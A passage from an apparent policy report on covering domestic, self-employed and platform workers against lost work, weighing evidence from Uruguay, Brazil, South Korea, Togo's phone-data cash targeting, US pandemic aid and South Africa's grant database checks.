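Uruguay's wage council, health reform, billing system and inspections overlapped, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the country's gains. The same is true of Spain's unemployment cover, contribution subsidy and new dismissal rule, which all came in one decree. Belgium's voucher combines a subsidy with a company that takes over the employer's duties, and a government that copied only one of these might get a very different result.

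Brazil shows the risk of covering domestic workers only above a threshold of days or hours. Households can avoid providing cover by staying below the threshold, and the workers who lose out are those with several small jobs. Uruguayan households use a domestic worker for about 15 hours a week on average, and many jobs of that size would fall below Brazil's threshold.

### Does protection destroy jobs?

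Employers' groups and some economists object that households will simply stop hiring if a domestic worker costs more. A family can clean its own floors, which makes this a more serious worry than it would be for a factory. Four studies bear on it:

| Reform | Effect on jobs | Effect on hours |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2002 minimum wage | No statistically significant change | No statistically significant change |
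| Uruguay, minimum wages 2006–16 | About 3 per cent fewer domestic jobs | Not reported |
| Brazil, 2013 amendment | More formal jobs, perhaps partly because workers moved out of the monthly group | Fewer |
| Brazil, 2013 and 2015 reforms | Some moves into unemployment, but the result is not robust | Slightly fewer |

The Uruguayan estimate is the best evidence for the objection. In *Uruguay's domestic workers boosted by minimum wage policy*, Espino, Salvador and colleagues (2018) used the size of the jump in the wage distribution at the legal minimum to infer what had happened to women who would otherwise have earned less. They found that the minimum wage eliminated some jobs and pushed some formal workers into informal ones, although inspections and publicity campaigns probably more than offset the move into informal work.

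Espino and colleagues give fuller results for the lowest-paid workers in *Informalidad laboral y políticas públicas de empleo* (2018). About 19 per cent had their pay raised to the minimum wage, 65 per cent stayed below it and 15 per cent left domestic work. In Montevideo 47 per cent left, compared with 8 per cent in other towns of more than 5,000 people. Espino and colleagues think most of these women moved to better jobs in a growing economy, which would explain why the capital, with more jobs on offer, had the highest figure. But the estimates assume that wages would be smoothly distributed without a minimum wage, and such large differences between places suggest that the estimates are rough.

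Two earlier studies of South Africa, one by Tom Hertz and one by Yamada, found signs of lost work, but Dinkelman and Ranchhod's later study did not. There are good reasons to prefer the later study. It left out rural areas, where a new farm minimum wage makes the effect harder to isolate, and it corrected the survey's population weights, which had made the number of domestic workers appear to change when it had not. But it relied on differences between only nine provinces, so it could have missed a modest loss of jobs.

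Evidence on minimum wages outside domestic work is similar. Uruguay raised its general minimum wage by 80 per cent in real terms in 2005, and *Minimum Wages and Low Wage Workers* (González-Pampillón and Vázquez-Grenno, 2025) found large pay gains for low earners and at most minimal job losses.

The evidence supports small losses of jobs or hours, well short of the collapse that opponents predicted. The losses were small partly because many households ignored the new rules or only partly followed them, so their costs rose by less than the law intended. No study shows what full compliance would do. Nearly all of these estimates also come from years when a family's only alternative to hiring a cleaner was to do the work itself. If household robots become cheap and good, raising the cost of hiring could cause larger losses than it did in Johannesburg in 2003, at least in rich countries.

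### What a domestic worker gets when the job ends

The reforms differ a great deal on unemployment benefit, the branch that matters most to a cleaner whose employers have bought a machine:

| Country | Unemployment cover | What she can claim |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Since 2003 | Insurance benefit, even if she loses only one of several employers |
| Uruguay | Since 2006 | The same scheme as other private employees |
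| Brazil | Compulsory since 2015 | Three monthly payments of one minimum wage, for monthly workers only |
| Philippines | Since 2019 | Up to two months at half of insured pay |
| Spain | Since October 2022 | Insurance benefit after 360 days of contributions |
| Belgium | Through the voucher company | The same benefits as other company employees |
| Argentina | None | Severance pay from the household |
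| Mexico | None | A withdrawal from her own pension savings |

In Uruguay, domestic workers made up 2.2 per cent of people drawing unemployment benefit in 2009, when the published figures begin, and 5.7 per cent in 2023, the highest share so far. They hold about 7 per cent of registered private-sector jobs, so they now claim almost in proportion to their numbers. This is good evidence that the benefit works for the women it covers. The payments are small, however, because they are based on the women's wages. In 2023 they averaged about 13,400 pesos (roughly $350) a month, 55 per cent of the average for all claimants.

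Most of these schemes are designed for jobs that end on a particular day, which rarely suits a cleaner with several employers. But under South African law, a domestic worker who loses one of her employers can claim if her remaining income is below the benefit she would have received for losing all of them. Spain also lets a worker who loses one part-time job draw a reduced benefit while she keeps the others.

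It is harder to insure a domestic worker when a family cuts her hours, because her contract continues. France provided this cover for a few months in 2020. Households that could not have their cleaner in during the lockdown declared the hours she would have worked and paid her 80 per cent of her usual net wage for them, and the state refunded the money. The state could do this within weeks because families already declared their cleaners' hours through online accounts.

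## Can self-employed and platform workers be covered without an employer?

A household that hires a cleaner can declare her hours because it is her employer. The juice seller has customers but no employer, and a ride-hailing driver usually has a contract that calls him self-employed. Governments have tried to cover such people through small combined payments, levies on transactions, subsidised saving and legal duties on platforms. Most of these schemes help with injury or old age, but hardly any pay when the work disappears.

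### One small payment for tax and insurance

A monotax replaces a small trader's separate taxes and social insurance contributions with a single payment. Uruguay introduced one in 2001 and opened it to many more trades in 2007. Traders pay BPS, the social insurance agency, which keeps the contribution and passes the rest to the tax office. They qualify for a pension and most other benefits, and can pay extra for health insurance, but they get no unemployment cover. The number of businesses in the scheme rose about tenfold between 2006 and 2013, to around 25,000, but the country has several hundred thousand self-employed people. A later version for poor households starts at a quarter of the full payment and rises to the full amount after three years.

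Brazil has done the same on a far larger scale. Its scheme for individual micro-entrepreneurs (MEI) began in 2009 and had more than 12 million members in 2025, according to Sebrae's *Características socioeconômicas do MEI no CadÚnico* (2026). A hairdresser or street vendor can register online in a day at almost no cost. Previously, registering a firm could take 120 days and cost R$2,000 ($385). A trader now pays R$82.05 (about $16) a month, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *Reajuste do boleto mensal do MEI deve chegar até R$ 200* (2026). Nearly all of this is a social insurance contribution, which the government sets at 5 per cent of the minimum wage. Contributors are entitled to maternity benefit, disability insurance and a pension, but not unemployment benefit.

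A flat payment takes a larger share of income from poorer workers. A vendor who makes R$1,000 a month pays 8 per cent of it, while one who makes R$5,000 pays less than 2 per cent. In the scheme's first two years the payment was about R$50 a month, and small firms could already use an older regime that took about 4 per cent. MEI therefore cut the tax bill only for people making more than about R$1,250 a month, roughly the top quarter of small entrepreneurs.

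Rocha, Ulyssea and Rachter (2018), in *Do lower taxes reduce informality?*, compared trades that the scheme admitted with trades that it left out. They found that free registration had no effect by itself. In April 2011 the government roughly halved the payment, and the share of small entrepreneurs who were formal then rose by 1.9 percentage points, from 20 per cent. All of the rise came from high earners. It peaked after six months and then faded to nothing. The scheme drew in existing informal businesses rather than new ones, and it reduced tax revenue.

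A newer study by A. Farias and R. H. Rocha, summarised in VoxDev's *Does making formality less costly actually pay off?* (2026), is more favourable to the scheme. Using the national business register, it finds a sharp and lasting rise in registered firms in the eligible trades. Their owners earned no more than before, but they drew many more social security benefits.

The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. An earlier version of Rocha, Ulyssea and Rachter's paper, *Do Entry Regulation and Taxes Hinder Firm Creation and Formalization?* (2014), counted people as formal only if they were contributing to social security. A hairdresser who registers and then stops paying stays on the business register for some time, but she no longer counts as a contributor. In May 2019, 54 per cent of members were behind with their payments, according to The Rio Times, and Rápido no Ar later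 put the figure at 40 per cent in two regions of São Paulo state. In March 2026 the tax authority again warned members in debt that they could lose their place in the scheme (RegFollower, 2026). Members who miss payments also lose their cover, sometimes just when their trade is doing badly.

By 2015 the scheme had cost the social security system R$2.56 for every real that members paid in. Farias and R. H. Rocha still judge it worthwhile because they estimate that members got R$1.64 of value for each real of net cost. This figure is R$2.56 divided by the net cost of R$1.56, which seems to ignore the real that members paid in. Subtracting that real gives a ratio of 1, which means the scheme simply transferred money from taxpayers to small traders, though insurance is usually worth more to people than its average payout. The cost has probably grown since 2015, because few members had contributed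 long enough by then to draw a pension.

Low-cost registration for the self-employed also gives firms a reason to turn employees into contractors. The Brazilian Report notes that new MEI registrations rose from about one million in 2017 to nearly three million in 2021, after a labour reform let firms outsource their core work. The pandemic also pushed many people into self-employment in those years, so the reform doesn't explain the whole increase. A salesman who registers as a micro-entrepreneur at his employer's request loses unemployment insurance and severance savings, but he still counts as formal in the statistics.

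### Levies on buildings, rides and deliveries

A levy-funded scheme takes its money from a transaction, so it doesn't need an employer to run a payroll. Since 1996 India has charged builders 1 per cent of the cost of larger construction projects, and state welfare boards are supposed to spend the money on construction workers. In 2018 the Supreme Court found that the states had collected more than ₹374 billion and spent about ₹95 billion, some of it on laptops and washing machines. By 2024 the total collected had passed ₹1 trillion, and the boards still held large unspent balances.

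The money accumulates because builders pay for each building, while workers have to register separately. A labourer must show that he did at least 90 days of construction work in the past year, which often requires a certificate from a reluctant contractor, and must then keep his registration up to date. Migrants who move between sites and states rarely manage this.

Still, the fund has paid for lost work when governments ordered it to. In the 2020 lockdown, states paid about 18 million registered workers a total of roughly ₹50 billion, or about ₹2,800 each. Delhi has also paid registered workers when winter smog forced building sites to close. These were one-off decisions, and a worker replaced by a concrete pump has no claim to payment.

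New York State created the Black Car Fund in 1999 for drivers of car services, whom the industry treats as independent contractors. Passengers pay a surcharge of roughly 2.5 to 3 per cent, which the company that dispatches the car passes on to the fund. State law treats the fund as the drivers' employer for workers' compensation only, so injured drivers get medical care and part of their lost pay. The fund later began covering Uber and Lyft drivers.

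China began a similar pilot in July 2022, in seven provinces and cities. Ride, delivery and freight platforms pay into an injury insurance fund, at a few hundredths of a yuan for most orders, and the workers pay nothing. Enrolment passed ten million within about three years. Cover generally applies only while a worker is carrying out an order, so a courier hit by a car between deliveries may get nothing.

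These two schemes avoid the trouble with India's building levy because the order that brings in the money also identifies the worker. India's new platform levy may not avoid it, because workers have to register on a government portal. The Code on Social Security requires platforms to pay 1 to 2 per cent of their annual turnover, up to a ceiling of 5 per cent of what they pay their workers. The code's list of possible benefits includes life, accident, health, maternity and old-age cover but not unemployment cover, though the government can add to the list.

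### What a 2 per cent charge on rides could buy

Suppose a ride-hailing driver makes 10 trips a day, 300 days a year, at an average fare of $4. Those 3,000 rides bring in $12,000 in fares, so a 2 per cent charge, or 8 cents a ride, would raise $240 a year for a fund that pays drivers' benefits. If running the fund takes a tenth of that, $216 is left.

After commission, fuel and repairs, the driver clears $500 a month. The fund offers him accident insurance, at an assumed cost of $100 a year, and half his usual income for three months if he loses his work, which comes to $750. In an ordinary year, 5 per cent of drivers claim the income benefit. Then driverless taxis take 40 per cent of the rides, and 4,000 drivers lose their work in a single year:

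| Thousands of dollars | Ordinary year | Driverless year, charge on human drivers' rides only | Driverless year, charge on all rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income after running costs | 2,160 | 1,296 | 2,160 |
| Accident insurance | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Benefit for lost work | 375 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Balance | +785 | −2,304 | −1,440 |

The charge pays for both benefits in normal times, but one bad year uses up the surplus from almost three ordinary years. If the charge also applies to driverless rides, a bad year uses up less than two years' surplus. A city that waits until driverless cars arrive to start the fund will have no surplus to draw on. The benefit lasts only three months, which may not be long enough for a driver who still owes money on his car.

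The result depends heavily on what the 2 per cent applies to. If the platform keeps a fifth of each fare and pays the charge only on that, it raises $48 per driver, less than half the assumed cost of accident cover. India's ceiling of 5 per cent of the driver's $9,600 is $480, so it would not limit the charge. The platform may also recover the charge from passengers or drivers. If drivers bear all of it, they pay about 4 per cent of their net income for their own insurance.

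A fund like this would also have to combine records from all the platforms to see whether a driver had lost work or only switched apps, and check that the driver had still been available for rides.

### Subsidised saving and voluntary insurance

Rwanda launched Ejo Heza, a long-term savings scheme open to anyone with a phone, in December 2018. To encourage people to join, the government fully matched the savings of poorer households and partly matched those of better-off ones, up to 18,000 francs a year. It also added life and funeral cover for those who saved enough. Savers receive a pension from the age of 55.

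By its fifth year the scheme had about three million accounts holding a little over 40 billion francs, an average of about 15,000 francs (less than $15) each. Even if all of that money belonged to people who had saved 18,000 francs a year for three years, they would make up at most about 28 per cent of account holders. The true share is lower because the balances include money from the government. Others may have saved smaller sums regularly, but local officials had enrolment targets, which tend to produce accounts that people open and then forget.

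In Nicaragua, Rebecca Thornton and colleagues (2010) offered informal workers up to six months of subsidised membership in the public health insurance scheme. About 20 per cent accepted, and fewer than 10 per cent of those were still enrolled after the subsidy ended.

Voluntary insurance against lost work has a further problem, because the people most eager to buy it are those who expect to need it. South Korea has let the self-employed join its unemployment insurance since 2012, and fewer than 1 per cent have done so. Savings do not have this problem, but a vendor with a $15 balance that she can't withdraw until she is 55 is not protected if she loses her customers next month.

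### Convention No. 193

The ILO's member states adopted the platform work convention on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Only two governments, the United States and New Zealand, voted against it. Eleven governments abstained, including Germany, the United Kingdom and India, according to RIPESS (2026), a network of solidarity economy organisations.

The convention covers work done through a platform, online or in person, so it includes couriers, cleaners and data labellers, whether they are employees or self-employed. It does not cover sites that only display job advertisements. De Stefano (2026) sets out the articles in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. He is a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and he tends to read loose wording in their favour.

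| Subject | Every platform worker | Employees only |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Full and prompt payment of whatever is due | At least the minimum wage, plus work expenses under national rules |
| Social security | Terms no worse than for other workers of the same status | |
| Automated systems | Notice, before starting, of systems that monitor work or make decisions about it | |
| Decisions by those systems | On request, a written explanation of serious ones, and a review of lost pay or a closed account | |
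| Losing the account | No removal on discriminatory or unlawful grounds | |

States must also make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the work and pay are organised in practice. The final text does not include a presumption of employment (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). Unions had hoped for this rule, which would have required platforms to prove that a worker was independent. States may exclude some platforms or workers after consultation. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

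Article 12, on social security, is the weak point for anyone who loses work to a machine. It promises a self-employed courier the same terms as other self-employed people, who in most countries have no unemployment cover. If Kenya ratified, a contractor who labels data in Nairobi would still have no unemployment benefit to claim, because Kenya doesn't have one. De Stefano concedes that the clause may leave gaps, but points out that states remain free to offer more.

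The rule on classification could do more for her, because she would be entitled to notice and severance pay under Kenyan law if the facts showed that she was really an employee. The articles on automated decisions might help a driver find out why the app has stopped sending him passengers. On De Stefano's reading, the platform would have to tell him which factors mattered, such as his ratings or cancellations. If the reason was that driverless cars were taking the rides, he would learn that but receive no money, because replacing drivers with cars is probably lawful.

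Women who find work through platforms often do it inside private homes. Hiriyur (2026) argues in *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion* that the convention largely leaves out specific protection for them. She attended the negotiations as a workers' delegate and says debate about platforms focuses on driving and delivery, which men dominate. The convention does protect all platform workers from harassment by clients and lets them leave a dangerous situation without penalty. A cleaner could use both rules, but she would have to rely on a platform to record what happened in a client's home.

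No state appears to have ratified the convention yet. In September 2026 unions in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, from the international federation of building workers' unions (BWI). The convention comes into force 12 months after two states ratify it, according to the law firm Garrigues, so it is unlikely to bind any government before the end of 2027.

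### South Korea's insurance for falling income

South Korea has gone further than the convention requires. In July 2021 it made unemployment insurance compulsory for a list of contractor occupations, including parcel couriers and insurance sellers, and in January 2022 it added delivery riders who work through apps. These workers did not have to become employees to be covered. A rider and the business each pay 0.8 per cent of the rider's earnings, and the platform collects and reports both shares. After 12 months of contributions within two years, a rider can claim 60 per cent of her usual earnings, up to a ceiling, for four to nine months.

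She can also claim if she gives up the work because her earnings have fallen by 30 per cent or more. This is close to what the labeller in Fresno needed as her pay shrank. If labelling were on the list, she would easily meet the 30 per cent condition, but she would have to give up the little work she had left in order to claim. People who earn less than about 800,000 won (roughly $600) a month from covered work are generally excluded, including many who combine small jobs.

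Korea's compulsory scheme avoids the selection problem that ruined its voluntary one, since riders who feel safe have to pay in too. It is also the only scheme here that gives self-employed people a standing right to income when their work dries up:

| Scheme | Injury or sickness | Old age | Loss of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay's monotax | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil's MEI | Yes | Yes | No |
| India's construction levy | Yes | Yes | Only by special decision |
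| India's platform levy | Allowed by law | Allowed by law | Not listed |
| New York's Black Car Fund | Yes | No | No |
| China's pilot | Injury | No | No |
| Ejo Heza | No, but some life cover | Yes | No |
| South Korea's contractor insurance | Under a separate scheme | No | Yes |

Injury and old age are easier to prove than a fall in self-employed income. Korea can check riders' earnings because the law requires platforms to hand over their records.

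### The dispute over platforms

Platform companies argue that rules modelled on employment would take away their workers' freedom to choose their hours. Drivers appear to value that freedom. Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier, Peter Rossi and Emily Oehlsen (2019) estimated from Uber's data that its US drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have from a less flexible arrangement. Oehlsen worked for Uber at the time. The study compares flexible work with fixed shifts, not with flexible work that includes insurance.

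The chief executive of Grab, which runs a ride, delivery and finance app across Southeast Asia, argues more broadly that platforms can raise informal workers' earnings and resilience without formalising them (Tan 2026, *AI and the Informal Economy*, in the IMF's magazine). He is an interested party, because Grab would have to pay for many of the alternatives and earns money from the loans he recommends.

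Grab lent $3.2 billion to drivers and merchants in 2025, and 68 per cent of the borrowers had never had formal credit before. Its software uses a driver's earnings record to set the credit limit, and takes repayments in proportion to each day's income. Half of the drivers who borrowed said they did so to avoid unlicensed lenders. More than 1.5 million drivers completed a training course, and average earnings per hour online rose by 5.5 per cent. Merchants who used Grab's AI assistant sold 15 per cent more.

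The credit figures are the strongest evidence here. A driver who can borrow from Grab instead of a loan shark is better off, and repayments that shrink when he earns less suit him better than fixed ones. The earnings figures are weaker evidence. Tan gives no comparison group, and an average can rise simply because the worst-paid drivers leave. Merchants who chose the assistant may have been growing already. In the Kenyan trial of AI advice, struggling businesses did worse.

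Credit also does not insure a driver against losing the work itself. His credit limit depends on his platform earnings, so he can borrow less as his earnings fall, and he still owes what he borrowed before. Grab offers hardship relief case by case if his earnings stop, but he has no right to it.

In *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy. Governments Must Respond* (2026), Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch argue that a company that sets pay, assigns tasks and can close a worker's account should have an employer's responsibilities. They call for a presumption of employment, pay for waiting time, social security and protection from arbitrary removal. They also argue that being able to choose when to log on does not justify leaving workers without protection from poverty pay or injury.

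Human Rights Watch describes Apraham Orfalian, a 74-year-old Uber driver in Beirut. In 2024 a passenger held a knife to his throat and stole his car and phone. Without the car he had no income and relied on help from his siblings. Grab's credit model would have offered him a smaller loan each week he didn't drive. Human Rights Watch heard similar accounts from workers in ten countries. These interviews show that the harm is real, but not how common it is. The organisation also cites a World Bank estimate of 435 million platform workers, which is the top of a range that starts at 154 million (Dragstra 2026, *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*).

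Human Rights Watch has the better argument on lost work, because someone has to pay in before the loss and voluntary arrangements rarely get enough people to do so. Its preferred remedy, employee status, is less certain. That status helps a driver only where employees have unemployment insurance that works, and Korea has insured riders without making them employees. Tan himself praises Malaysia's Gig Workers Act of March 2026 for extending social security to gig workers without making them employees. He also wants governments to measure how much informal workers' earnings vary from month to month. Grab already uses records that would show this to set credit limits, and an insurance fund could use them to decide when to pay.

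Either approach would leave out most informal workers. Even 435 million platform workers, some of whom are formal, would equal only about a fifth of the world's informal workers. No app records the juice seller's sales, so neither Grab nor anyone running a platform levy would know she had lost her customers.

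## Can cash and public work reach people who have no employment record?

In 2020 governments had to pay people like the juice seller within weeks, because lockdowns had emptied the streets where they traded. Countries launched more than 3,300 social assistance programmes and paid cash to over 1.5 billion people, according to estimates cited in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

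It was easier to identify who had lost income during lockdowns than it is with automation. When a whole city closed, officials did not need to ask whether a street seller had lost income, or why. A conveyor belt displaces some porters but not others. The emergency schemes are therefore good evidence on whether a state can find and pay informal workers, but weaker evidence on whether it can tell which of them a machine has displaced.

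### Four emergency schemes

Togo, Brazil, South Africa and the United States all paid people who had no employer to confirm their work. The Togolese figures below come from Aiken and colleagues, and the Brazilian ones from officials who spoke at a World Bank webinar in 2021. The US dates come from *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The US headcount comes from *7 things we learned about unemployment insurance during the pandemic*, by the workers' rights group NELP, and may be too high because people sometimes claimed for several past weeks at once.

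| Scheme | How people applied | People paid | Speed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, Novissi (first phase) | Short code on any mobile phone, plus a voter number | About 510,000 | Opened 8 April 2020, about a month after the first cases | About $20 a month |
| Brazil, Auxílio Emergencial | App or website, or automatically from a social register | 68.3 million | First payments six days after the law | R$600 (about $107) a month at first |
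| South Africa, Social Relief of Distress grant | Online or by phone message | 8 to 10 million in recent years | First payments in May 2020, most of them later | R350 a month, now R370 (about $20) |
| United States, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Claim to the state unemployment agency | Up to 14.6 million at the peak | 33 of 53 states and territories paying within five weeks | $232 a week on average, plus temporary supplements |

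Togo and Brazil moved fastest, although informal work is far more common in both than in the United States. US states had to fit a new kind of claim into old computer systems built around employers' wage records. In Wisconsin, fewer than 1,000 people had received a first payment by the end of May.

### Togo: choosing recipients from phone records

Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. It instead used a voter register from late 2019, in which people had stated their occupation. Anyone registered with an informal occupation in Greater Lomé, the area around the capital, could claim cash, which was sent to their phone. The entries were fairly reliable because nobody knew in 2019 that their answer would affect whether they got money. A second scheme that asked the same question could not rely on the answers in the same way, because people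 would know this.

The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (its smallest districts), but it could afford to pay only 29 per cent of them. Researchers helped it choose:

1. They found the poorest cantons from wealth estimates that another team had derived from satellite images.
2. In September 2020 they interviewed 8,915 phone subscribers in those areas about their possessions and living conditions, and estimated how poor each one was.
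3. They trained an algorithm to link the answers to each person's phone records. Such records typically include the time and length of calls, the nearest phone mast, data use and mobile money payments, according to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024).
4. The algorithm scored the other subscribers, and the government paid registered people whose predicted spending was below $1.25 a day.

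Aiken and colleagues compared this with other methods by asking what share of the poorest 29 per cent each one would miss, which they call the exclusion error:

| Method of choosing recipients | Missed in the 100 poorest cantons (%) | Missed in a simulated national scheme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal occupation, as in the first phase | 78 | 76 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 | 55 |
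| Phone records with machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Farm workers first | 59 | 48 |
| Register of household possessions | 70 | 46 |
| Register with a ten-question poverty score | No data | 40 |
| Register with a full set of household characteristics | No data | 37 |

Phone records did better than any other method Togo could have used in those cantons, but they still missed more than half of the poorest people. Choosing at random would have missed about 70 per cent. The published summary says that phone data cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with choosing by place. These are proportional changes, so a 21 per cent cut means missing 53 per cent of the poorest people instead of 67 per cent. In the national simulation, the error was 9 to 35 per cent higher with phone records than with a full social register. The simulation assumes that the register's information is up to date and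 that its formula fits perfectly, which makes the register look more accurate than it would be in practice.

The first phase looks worst in the table because informal workers in the capital are not the poorest people in Togo. But it was meant to replace the income of people whom the lockdown had stopped from working. A scheme for displaced workers would also have to choose between replacing lost income and helping the poorest, since a driver who has lost his fares may still be better off than a subsistence farmer.

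Most of the poorest people never completed registration, so the algorithm's accuracy made no difference to them. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the algorithm recognised 47 per cent of the poorest among them and the steps were independent, about 14 in every 100 of the poorest would have received money, though this is a rough figure because the steps overlap. Only a third of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. People could claim using a SIM card in a borrowed phone, which helped some of those without one.

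A randomised trial of the rural phase, summarised in J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, covered 49,083 eligible people. Of these, 27,673 received five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50, and the others got the same total later. The payments improved food security by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072. Both gains are small, since a gain of 0.064 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile.

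Aiken and colleagues suggest that phone data might one day identify the people whose spending had fallen most, which is what a scheme for displaced workers would need. The trial gives some reason for doubt, because when the same team tried to measure its benefits from phone records instead of interviews, the results did not match (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*). Losing a livelihood is a much bigger change than gaining $15 a month, so it might show up more clearly, but nobody has demonstrated this. The model's precision also fell by 10 to 14 per cent when its data were about 18 months old, nearly cancelling its advantage over choosing recipients by place.

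### Brazil: generous, fast and hard to check

Brazil's Congress explicitly aimed Auxílio Emergencial ("emergency aid") at informal workers (WIEGO 2024). The government paid eligible people without a new application if they were already on the Cadastro Único, a register of about a third of the population. Everyone else could apply through an app. A computer compared each of 57 million requests with 17 official databases, including records of wages, pensions and deaths, and officials approved 38.2 million. The government treated most people who had no formal job in these databases as informal workers, so the lack of an employment record, which usually excludes people, helped them qualify.

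In *The Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Poverty, Inequality, and Employment*, Nazareno and de Castro Galvao (2023) cite an estimate that extreme poverty fell from 5 to 4 per cent, but would have risen to 14 per cent without the transfers. They followed the same households from month to month and found no clear sign that recipients left the workforce. They caution against reading their results as cause and effect, because their data begin after the pandemic did.

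In *Strengthening Income Stabilization through Social Protection in Emerging and Developing Economies*, Brollo, Lara Ibarra and Campante Vale (2024) found that Brazil's ordinary benefits would have absorbed only about a quarter of the fall in household income, and that unemployment insurance would have helped better-off families more. The emergency aid more than made up the difference for poorer households, at a large cost to the budget.

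Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, estimated in TCU's *Balanço da Fiscalização do Auxílio Emergencial* (2022) that R$54 billion, about 18 per cent of the total, went to people who did not qualify or who received too much:

- About 7.3 million more people received the aid than a household survey suggested were eligible.
- About 6.4 million more women than expected received the double payment for single mothers.

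The survey dated from 2019, so some of the 7.3 million may have become poor only when the pandemic hit. But by August 2020 auditors had found 3.7 million clearly improper recipients, including more than 700,000 soldiers and civil servants and over 60,000 dead people. The government could have caught most of them with records it already held but had not yet fully combined. It could not check what people earned informally or who lived with whom, so it had to rely on what they reported.

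The audit court also found 3.3 million people in need who met the rules but got nothing. They tended to be black or brown, to be less literate, and to live on the edges of cities or in the interior (TCU's *Emergency Aid processing has undue inclusion and exclusion of individuals*). *Emergency Aid in Brazil* (2022), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, traces such exclusions to missing documents, lack of internet access, outdated databases and the difficulty of challenging a refusal.

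### The United States: paying the self-employed on their word

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which at first accepted claimants' own statements about their past work, paid out $131.1 billion. GAO found higher fraud rates in PUA than in the other pandemic unemployment programmes, although the Labor Department said GAO's overall fraud estimate was probably too high (GAO, *Unemployment Insurance*, 2023).

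The US Department of Labor estimates that 35.9 per cent of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) money was paid improperly. According to the think tank AEI, this consists mainly of 17.0 per cent that states definitely overpaid and 17.4 per cent that nobody could confirm as proper or improper. The unconfirmed part is not all fraud, because it would include payments to an honest cleaner who worked for cash and had no papers to show.

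Weak identity checks explain some of the losses. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a 2024 review of the states' controls, reports that 35 per cent of the states surveyed checked government-issued identity documents in April 2020, and 85 per cent did at the peak. States that applied a new check only to new claims kept paying old fraudulent ones. A government can set up identity checks in advance. Togo tied each claim to a voter number, and Brazil tied each claim to a tax number.

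Tighter checks can also keep out people who qualify. In Wisconsin, 43.3 per cent of white applicants and 21.9 per cent of black applicants received PUA, while in New York the rates were almost equal. GAO could not tell how much of Wisconsin's gap came from the way officials reviewed claims and how much from fraudsters who used particular identities.

The effect of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) alone on poverty is unclear, but unemployment benefits of all kinds kept about 1.4 million American children out of poverty in 2020, according to the Census Bureau's *Expanded Unemployment Insurance Benefits During Pandemic Lowered Poverty Rates*. The US Government Accountability Office interviewed 48 contractors and other workers without standard jobs, and those who had received PUA generally said they needed it for basic expenses. The programme ended in September 2021, and the self-employed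 were again left without cover.

### When a database refuses a claim

South Africa is the best-documented case of automated checks shutting people out, because campaigners took the government to court. The Social Relief of Distress grant goes to adults with almost no income and no other support. Each month the grant agency, SASSA, compares applicants with government databases and checks whether the money coming into their bank accounts exceeds a limit, which in recent years has been R624 (about $35). The process often excluded people who had received occasional help from friends or relatives, according to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*. For example, the check may count R700 from a brother for a funeral as income.

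The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the rules with affidavits from 79 applicants. They objected to online-only applications, the wide definition of income and the rule against new evidence on appeal. In January 2025 the High Court of South Africa (2025) found that the regulations had kept eligible people out. It struck down several of them and held that failing to pay approved applicants was unlawful.

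The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The campaigners told the court that databases wrongly excluded applicants in 33 per cent of cases and that 99 per cent of appeals failed (allAfrica (2026)). Both figures come from one side of the case. Nearly all appeals could fail because the refusals were right, or because an appeal applies the same test to the same data. The judges asked whether the system shut out people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

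India has had a similar problem with its rural work scheme. In 2022–23, while linking the scheme's records to biometric identity numbers, officials deleted more than 50 million workers from the register, over three times as many as the year before. The official reasons included duplicates, deaths and workers who no longer wanted work. Many of the deletions were probably correct, but field researchers found people whose job cards had been cancelled by mistake and who learned of it only when they asked for work.

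The best test of such checks comes from the Indian state of Jharkhand. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2020) studied a randomised rollout of fingerprint checks for subsidised food, in a programme with 15 million beneficiaries. The checks alone did not reduce theft, but they cut the food that reached households without a linked identity number by 10 per cent. When the state later used the new records to reduce shopkeepers' supplies, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount that genuine recipients got. Both steps would look successful if judged only by the money the government saved.

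### Bolsa Família: a register that already exists

Emergency schemes end with the emergency, so a worker whose trade disappears in an ordinary year needs a permanent programme. Brazil's Bolsa Família has paid poor families a monthly benefit since 2003, on condition that their children attend school and have health checks. Families declare their income at a municipal office and do not have to show that anyone has worked or lost a job. A street vendor whose takings collapse can update her declared income and may then qualify.

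How quickly families receive Bolsa Família depends on the budget. Before the pandemic, more than a million approved families were waiting for a place, so a vendor could qualify and still receive nothing for months. After the emergency aid ended, the government raised the permanent benefit, and since 2023 the minimum has been R$600 per family. A family whose income rises moderately above the limit can keep half its benefit for a time, which makes it less risky to accept a declared job.

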